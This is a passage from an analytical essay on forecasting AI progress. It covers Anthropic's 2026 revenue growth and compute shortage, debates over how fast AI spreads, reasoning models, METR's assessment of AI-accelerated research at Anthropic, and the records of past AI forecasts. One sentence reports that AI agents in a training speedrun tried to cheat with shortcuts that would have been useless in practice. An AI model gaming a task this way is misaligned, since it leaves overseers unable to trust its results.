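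The error about the date did little harm because waiting cost Anthropic little. One person had built the prototype, and the team deliberately kept it simple. Cherny estimated that elaborate software around a model might improve its results by 10–20%, but that the next model would usually erase the gain. Anthropic also had other products to sell in the meantime. A bet on future models can succeed even if the company misjudges when they will arrive, as long as it can afford to be early.

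Other companies made much the same bet but could not wait for it to succeed. Adept, which former Google and OpenAI researchers founded in 2022, set out to build agents that would operate ordinary office software. It raised more than $400 million, but in June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and several colleagues before Adept had a widely used product. The models were probably too weak. Amodei recalled in his February 2026 interview with Patel that Claude scored only about 15% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, when Anthropic first released that ability in late 2024. By the time of the interview, its score had reached 65–70%. traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei* quotes him as saying that Claude Code would also have failed in 2022 because the models were too weak.

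Cherny estimates that half of his ideas are bad. Companies rarely publish a list of the products they built for a future model and then dropped, so Claude Code shows that the strategy can work but not how often it does.

### Anthropic's first quarter of 2026

Demand for coding agents helped Anthropic's revenue grow at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in one quarter. *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes Amodei's remarks to developers on May 6, 2026, in which he said the company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth.

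The quarter's growth was much closer to the plan than those two numbers suggest. Tenfold growth in a year means multiplying revenue by the fourth root of ten, or about 1.78, each quarter. Revenue slightly more than tripled instead. Starting from the annualised revenue of roughly $9 billion that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, the difference looks like this:

| | Growth in one quarter | Growth if it lasted a year | Annualised revenue after one quarter |
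|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the planned range | 1.78 times | 10 times | $16 billion |
| Revenue triples | 3 times | 81 times | $27 billion |

Revenue therefore ended the quarter about 70% above the top of the plan (3 ÷ 1.78 = 1.69). Several accounts give a much larger gap. According to a chart caption in VentureBeat, growth exceeded the company's forecasts by a factor of eight. Revenue would have exceeded the plan by that much only if the actual and planned growth rates had both continued for a full year (1.69⁴ ≈ 8). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, explains in the text that the 80-fold figure is annualised, but the title leaves this out.

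Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects recent sales over a year, so it rises sooner than the revenue in a company's accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter and, on preliminary figures, more than $11.5 billion in the second. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Year-on-year growth was therefore only moderately faster than the tenfold rate Anthropic was used to.

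OpenAI argued internally that Anthropic's revenue run rate of $30 billion in April was about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counted sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. If Anthropic counted those sales the same way throughout, and their share of the total stayed about the same, the objection affects the level of revenue but not its growth rate.

Amodei had expected growth to slow. In February, already knowing that January had added "another few billion", he told Patel he would guess that the curve "bends somewhat this year". Within weeks it had steepened. He may still be right about the year as a whole. Tenfold growth for the year would bring the run rate to about $90 billion by the end of December. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the run rate had passed $47 billion by late May, so it would have to almost double in the remaining seven months to reach that level.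 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that growth slowed in the third quarter, and expects that it picked up again in the fourth.

A forecast for the following quarter was much closer. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion for the second quarter, and the preliminary figure was about 6% higher. But Anthropic made this forecast partway through the quarter, when it could already see how much its customers were spending.

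### The compute shortage

Most software companies would welcome an unexpected 70%, because serving another customer costs them very little. An AI company needs chips for each additional user, and Amodei told Patel that a data centre takes a year or two to build. He said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that planning for 80-fold growth would not have been rational, because a company that did so and grew only tenfold would have an eighth of its planned revenue.

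By spring, Anthropic was short of compute. Claude Code customers faced stricter usage limits, which were lower at peak hours, and some posted that they were cancelling their subscriptions. The company acknowledged that the strain on its infrastructure had made the service less reliable. Some complaints were about other problems. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that three bugs, which Anthropic had missed in its own tests, also made Claude Code worse for several weeks from March 4.

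On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. It also doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code on its paid plans and stopped lowering limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers. The company had recently signed much larger agreements with Google, Broadcom and Amazon, but most of that capacity would not arrive until late 2026 or 2027.

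Colossus 1 was available because Elon Musk's xAI, which built it, had too few users to fill it. VentureBeat reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, never attracted enough of them. xAI had overestimated demand, and its spare compute partly covered the shortage caused by Anthropic's underestimate.

The shortage also makes it harder to judge how wrong Anthropic's forecast was, because revenue reflects only what customers were able to buy. If some would have used more Claude without the limits, demand exceeded the plan by even more than revenue did, and nobody knows how much more.

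### Forecasts that proved too high

ChatGPT, Claude Code and Anthropic's first quarter are famous because demand was higher than expected, so they are a poor guide to whether companies usually underestimate demand. Humane, a start-up that made a wearable AI assistant called the Ai Pin, hoped to sell 100,000 of them in 2024. The New York Times reported that it had about 10,000 orders by early April. Humane had overestimated demand by about the same factor as OpenAI's most optimistic bettor had underestimated demand for ChatGPT. It sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025 and disabled the device.

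The Ai Pin used language models similar to ChatGPT's to answer questions, but it cost $699 plus a monthly subscription, and reviewers found it slow and unreliable. Someone who expected products to become popular just because they used such models would have been right about ChatGPT but badly wrong about the Ai Pin.

A commercial forecast Amodei made in 2025 may also prove too optimistic. Asked when a company with a single employee would first be worth $1 billion, he said 2026, with a 70–80% chance, according to traeai. In May 2026 he said it "hasn't quite happened yet", though the forecast runs until December 31. He said there were two-person start-ups worth $1 billion and one-person companies worth hundreds of millions, but he named none, so outsiders can't check how close the forecast has come.

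### How fast AI spreads through the economy

Each of these cases concerns one company, but a forecast of transformative AI has to cover the whole economy. Amodei told Patel that he thinks the models' ability and their spread through the economy are both growing exponentially, with the spread lagging behind. He expects the models to spread faster than any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

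Amodei attributed the delay mostly to how large organisations work. A programmer at a start-up can install Claude Code and use it the same day. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. The company's leaders have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain this to the managers below them, and arrange for 3,000 developers to start using it. He said this puts such companies many months behind the start-ups. He thought that even after powerful AI exists, trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two to arrive, or five at the very most.

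Patel suspected that people in the industry blame slow adoption when the real problem is what AI systems can't yet do. A new employee takes months to learn a job, while an AI system can read a company's files in minutes. An employer can't be sure in advance how good a candidate will be, but once it finds a good AI system, it can run as many copies as it likes. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year worldwide. Patel argued that if AI could do the same work, employers should find it easier to adopt AI than to hire a person.

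The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If lawyers and managers cause the delay, even a model that could do everything would take years to spread. If missing abilities cause it, adoption could speed up sharply once developers supply them. The history of the tractor fits both explanations. Cherny told Platformer that an inventor in Iowa built the first tractor in the 1890s, yet tractors did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. Farmers needed training and money, which supports Amodei's explanation. Early tractors were also bad at many jobs, and one that could handle wheat might not handle corn, which supports Patel's.

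Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as they argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan defended this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra. He argues that AI agents have to learn to handle unusual situations, and that much of this learning can happen only inside real organisations doing real work. Developers therefore can't speed it up just by adding compute. People will also be reluctant to let agents learn by making mistakes where those mistakes could do serious harm.

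He explained which agents already worked by how much harm their errors did. An agent that writes research reports was more useful than one that shops, because a user can ignore a bad paragraph but has to pay for a bad purchase. He said that as AI takes over some tasks, people's jobs will shift towards those it still can't do. He expected the effect on the rest of the world to be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

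In 2026, Cherny described asking Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to book eight flights and five hotels. It worked for a couple of hours and got everything right except one hotel, which cost about $5,000 a night. Both sides could cite this result. Cowork did far better than the agents of 2025 could, but it made the kind of mistake Narayanan had in mind, and Cherny had to notice it and ask for another booking.

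The commercial evidence from 2026 supports Amodei so far. VentureBeat reports that by May, Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. The online retailer Mercado Libre had 23,000 engineers using Claude Code. When Cherny asked a couple of hundred start-up founders whether Claude wrote all of their code, half raised their hands. Only one person said that AI wrote none of it.

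But these figures come mainly from Anthropic and its customers, and they mostly concern software. Amodei says that software engineers adopt new technology faster than other workers. Start-up founders are faster still, since they have no old systems to replace. Cherny acknowledged that coding was not yet solved for organisations with large, complicated codebases, such as NASA. A few buyers also account for much of the spending. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

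Even very fast growth has not yet taken AI far into the economy. Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion in late May was about a tenth of one percent of the $50 trillion that Patel gave for the world's wages. How long it would take to reach $5 trillion, a tenth of those wages, depends almost entirely on how quickly growth slows down:

| Growth each year | Time to go from $47 billion to $5 trillion |
|---|---|
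| 10 times | 2 years |
| 3 times | 4 years |
| 2 times | 7 years |
| 1.3 times | 18 years |

Amodei told Patel that powerful AI might be compelling enough to keep revenue growing three- to tenfold a year, even in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which corresponds to the top two rows. Narayanan's timeline of decades would require growth to fall to something like the last row fairly soon. Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 showed no sign of so large a fall, but a company that sells mostly to the fastest adopters would see little sign of it until it had to rely on slower ones.

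Slow adopters may take a long time because they have to reorganise their work as well as buy a subscription. Cherny cited a 1990 Harvard Business Review article about companies that had bought computers. Companies became much more productive if they threw out their filing cabinets and reorganised their work around the machines, but not if they kept their paper and put one computer in the corner. Both kinds of customer pay, so revenue figures don't show which ones have reorganised.

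Narayanan said he would count it against his view if AI systems trained on games, code and simulations did well at open-ended work in the real world. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't. Narayanan would also take it as strong evidence against his view if AI companies began letting their own systems manage teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. Anthropic's staff ask Claude how to file an expense claim, according to Cherny, but that is still far from letting it decide what the company buys.

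Ajeya Cotra, who argued the other side in that conversation, thought that she and Narayanan were partly answering different questions. AI won't replace the last job until the most cautious users adopt it, which could take a long time in fields such as medicine and law. But the first drastic effects require only that the least cautious users adopt it. Cotra was most worried about criminals, who don't wait for legal approval, and about AI companies that use their own models to build better ones before the rest of the world has noticed much change.

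## When the pace of progress itself changes

If AI companies use their own models to build better ones, as Cotra expects, progress could speed up after forecasters measure it. When the pace changes, extrapolating the earlier trend gives the wrong date, even if every past measurement was accurate.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every eight months for four years and then starts doubling every four months. Eight months after the change, it has doubled eight times in 56 months. A forecaster who averages over the whole period gets one doubling every seven months and expects the horizon to grow about elevenfold in the next two years. If the new pace lasts, it will grow 64-fold. A forecaster who looks only at the latest models notices the change sooner, but also sees false changes whenever two unusually good models come out close together.

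A new training method probably steepened the trend in 2024, and the use of AI in AI research may be steepening it again.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Users could ask earlier models to do this, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it well, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model learned to break problems into steps, correct its mistakes and give up on approaches that were failing.

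OpenAI found that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to answer each question. On the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

Anyone who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed this improvement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, the successor to o1. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. These scores appear to come from an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The record on that index rose by about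 11.5 points in the eleven months after o3's release in April 2025. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take nearly two years.

Some researchers had foreseen that models could do better by thinking longer. In 2021 Andy Jones found that programs playing the board game Hex could make up for less training by thinking longer during the game. Noam Brown, who had helped build a poker program that beat top professionals, found that 20 seconds of thought per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he said he would try to make such methods general, and that success might one day bring language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that models could so far use only a few minutes' worth of thought on a problem, and that teaching them to use months' worth would be an enormous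 gain.

All three statements were right about the direction, but none gave a date for when the method would work. Brown and his colleagues could watch their own unpublished results improve, while most outsiders had only the scores of models that did not yet use the method.

FrontierMath is an example of how little people could learn from those scores. In November 2024, Epoch AI published this benchmark of original problems that can take specialist mathematicians hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, commenting on some of the hardest problems, expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. On December 20, about six weeks after the benchmark's release, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems.

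The earlier scores were so close to zero that there was no trend to extend. But the announcement made the jump look larger than it was for users. OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, ran the test itself on an unreleased version of the model. The version it released in April 2025 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it, which was still five times the previous best after only five months.

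The change affected more than mathematics. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also notes that it cannot tell from the data how much reinforcement learning and longer thinking time each contributed, because developers increased both over the same few months.

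### How AI research could speed itself up

A new training method may speed up progress once, after which progress continues at the new rate. AI that does AI research could keep speeding it up, because each better model would help researchers build the next one sooner.

Suppose some measure of ability has to double ten times, and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

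4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 26 months

Small differences in the rate of change have large effects on the date:

| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 26 months |
| 5% shorter | 32 months |
| The same | 40 months |
| 10% longer | 64 months |

The speed-up would be hard to detect early on. The first three doublings take 10.8 months if each is 10% shorter than the one before, and 12 months if they are all equal. This five-week difference is far too small to see in measurements as uncertain as METR's time horizons. By the time the two trends are clearly different, much of the warning time has passed.

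The formula also can't hold forever. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, even infinitely many doublings would take no more than 40 months, so the formula implies that ability would become infinite within that time. The doublings must eventually stop getting shorter, and disagreements about an "intelligence explosion" are largely about how soon they would stop.

### What could cancel the effect

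The time each doubling of ability takes is the research it requires divided by the company's research speed. Suppose each doubling makes the company's research 30% faster. If each doubling requires 17% more research than the last, it takes 0.9 times as long (1.17 ÷ 1.30), as in the 26-month example. If it requires 30% more, the pace stays the same. If it requires 43% more, it takes 1.1 times as long.

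Ideas often get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips still improved at a fairly steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers. AI could likewise do a great deal of extra research and just keep an existing trend going.

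Compute is another constraint. AI may propose thousands of experiments a day, but a company can run only as many as its chips allow. Some experiments also take months, because certain problems appear only in large training runs. If a project spends half its time waiting for such runs, it can become at most twice as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

Improvements may also depend on training data as well as the model's design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of publicly known methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI that only improved the model's design would therefore be improving the smaller source of gains. But AI can also select and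 write training data. The experiments also used a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a leading model, so the results may not hold at that scale.

In one direct test, METR had AI agents compete in a speedrun, a contest to train a model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were unoriginal. Agents also tried to cheat with shortcuts that would have been useless in practice. The gains were small, but many people had already worked on the speedrun and had probably found the easiest improvements.

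### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

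The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If the pace doubled and METR's guess is right, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help.

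The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions that explanation in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's assessment. The comment notes that OpenAI's models made the record on Epoch's index start rising about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. If AI research had added a new acceleration to the old one, the record should be rising about four times as fast as it originally did, and it isn't. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

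Part of the change may be due to a single large model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that the data fit a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Progress would still have accelerated, but by less.

METR had seen evidence that might settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions cover estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks. This makes the more alarming interpretations hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as showing no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant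 contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

A company may not know exactly how much AI is speeding up its work. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as considerable but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report whose central estimate was just below twofold. METR calculated that one of the main indicators in it implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15.

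### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence on pretraining comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

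*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, with compute growing at a steady rate, the fall should have gradually slowed.

A forecast depends heavily on which slope it uses. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Forecasters who knew the date would still not know which abilities to expect. In response to OpenAI's chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

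Different causes could produce the same bend. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simpler one than AI speeding up research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and the extra compute together.

A rough calculation shows this is plausible. If OpenAI had its 0.76 model by September 2026, loss had fallen by 0.15 in the three and a half years since GPT-4's release, or about 0.043 a year. That is twice the old slope, but far less than seven times. The fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog if gw is right, but stay fast or get faster if AI is increasingly driving the research. A few months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

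OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wishes for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether OpenAI had found better methods or had mainly used more compute.

The measurements are open to some doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how it divides text into tokens. The new tokens are longer on average and so harder to predict. Without a correction, they would hide some of the progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later acceleration look too large. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz, who writes the blog,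 doubts it.

Abilities don't necessarily improve seven times as fast when loss falls seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much models improve without any change in loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on Epoch's index at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the record score among those models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of their progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining. The share may differ for the leading companies' models.

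METR found the opposite mismatch, in which the trend in loss bent sharply in 2026 but Epoch's and METR's capability indexes did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. A model with a much lower loss might then have a smaller lead on tasks that allow long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

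### The choice of experiments

If compute limits AI research, the ability to choose good experiments, which researchers call research taste, matters more than coding speed. Research taste includes designing an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations and interpreting an ambiguous result. *TastyBench* describes it as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of chips.

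In a hypothetical example, a company has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a year, and one in ten produces a useful result. If using a model to choose experiments raises that to one in five, the company gets 20 useful results a year from the same chips instead of 10.

Scarce compute would therefore hold AI research back less if models acquired good research taste. Researchers have studied taste less than engineering. *TastyBench* notes that this is partly because automating engineering alone could speed up AI research to a worrying degree.

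Taste is also hard to measure. The ability to choose which problem deserves months of a company's compute is especially hard to test, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. An advantage in small experiments might not carry over to the largest training runs.

People at AI companies report that AI is speeding up their work. Yann Dubois of OpenAI says progress feels sudden partly because of feedback from the company's own use of AI, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He also cites greater reliability and the spread of reinforcement learning to real-world work, so he doesn't single out AI research as the cause.

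### What forecasters concluded in November 2026

The evidence led some people to shorten their forecasts. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

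A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Pachocki draws a similar comparison when he writes that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The comparison partly holds, because a new training method can be checked, like a proof, by seeing whether it lowers the loss. But a computer can check a proof cheaply, while a promising training method may need an expensive run to show whether it works at full scale. Models with good research taste would still need some of these runs, though fewer.

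Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His forecast therefore leaves a serious chance that Patel's dates are right, or even too late.

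Erdil had explained why he expected a slower course in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Tamay Besiroglu on Metacast. The two compare AI with the industrial revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. In their view, very intelligent AI would similarly be one of many changes needed. If they are right, other parts of the economy would hold back the transformation even if AI research improved rapidly.

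Patel and Erdil are also predicting the dates of different events. AI could match the best expert in every field by 2030 while people still did much of the world's work until 2040, because machines, factories and institutions would take time to change. They disagree more sharply about whether AI can automate AI research in the next few years, and about how much progress would follow before a shortage of compute or the difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down.

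Others that month expected an even earlier change. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, expects superintelligence to start changing humanity's future in 2027. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) cites experts who say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasts that move this far in a few months reflect new information, but they also show that the earlier dates deserved little confidence.

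## How well forecasts of AI progress have done

Nobody can yet score the forecasts people revised in November 2026, but many older ones have passed their deadlines. Since 2016, surveys and tournaments have collected predictions about AI from researchers, experienced forecasters and the public. The organisers wrote the questions and recorded the predictions in advance, so this record doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

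### The AI Impacts surveys of researchers

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She explains their methods in the group's *FAQ*. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school essay and proving publishable theorems.

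Levermore (2023) scored these answers for AI Impacts and concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. They had expected nine milestones to happen by early 2023, and he judged that ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. To check whether they had leaned in one direction, he also calculated what they would have scored with different timelines. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen sooner by the same factor (0.29).

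The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the same list and also found no overall bias, with six milestones ahead of forecast and six behind. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not.

Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper agree that the 2016 answers were reasonably calibrated, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023) they point out that errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. For example, the researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021.

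The timing of these assessments also made the researchers look more accurate than they were. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. In 2023 that forecast could not yet be counted as wrong, but AI reached that standard by 2026, forty years early.

The next survey did much worse. In the summer of 2022, Grace asked about 740 researchers the same questions, and most of them had not taken part before. By Alexander's count, nine of the milestones had already been reached or were reached within about a year. The researchers' median dates were too late for all nine, and the actual dates for eight fell outside their 90% intervals. They expected a program to match the best poker players in 2027, although one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey, when the researchers had put them between four and ten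 years away. Some of the other errors may have occurred because respondents assumed that a survey would not ask about things that had already happened.

Alexander suspects that many respondents were reporting how hard a task sounded. "About six years" may feel like the right answer for a moderately hard task in both 2016 and 2022. Someone with a fixed date in mind would have given the same date in both surveys, while someone who always said "six years from now" would have moved it back by six years. The median change was three years, halfway between the two. On this explanation, the researchers of 2016 looked prescient partly because the moderately hard tasks turned out to be about six years away.

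The surveys' estimates for human-level AI are even less stable. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every *occupation* it was 2138. Grace had intended these as two ways of asking the same thing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date for tasks was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

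### Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament

In other exercises, forecasters predicted numbers that anyone could check. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid experienced forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI models would reach on two difficult benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 7% to about 13% by the end of June 2022 and considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, but the best model reached 68%.

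AI experts probably would not have done better. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the experts he talked to also underestimated progress.

The MATH result depended on timing. Google published its paper on Minerva, a model that scored 50%, one day before the deadline. If the paper had come out two days later, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 13% would have been too high. Chance timing explains only part of the error, because the forecasters did not expect a score of about 50% until 2025.

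Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 for the following summer, and these were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. This is encouraging but covers only two questions.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a larger test. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier and mostly political questions, and 89 experts on various dangers to humanity. They worked in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

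| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought these four outcomes unlikely, but the experts gave them a higher average probability (24.6%) than the superforecasters did (9.7%). The expert group was small, however, and only about nine AI specialists answered one of the main AI questions. The four outcomes also depend on the same progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

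The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

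Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. If each chip costs $2 an hour, a run on 100,000 chips, roughly the number OpenAI used for Astra, would pass $180 million in 38 days.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most were readers of its newsletter or followers on social media, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

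| Benchmark | Best score before the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
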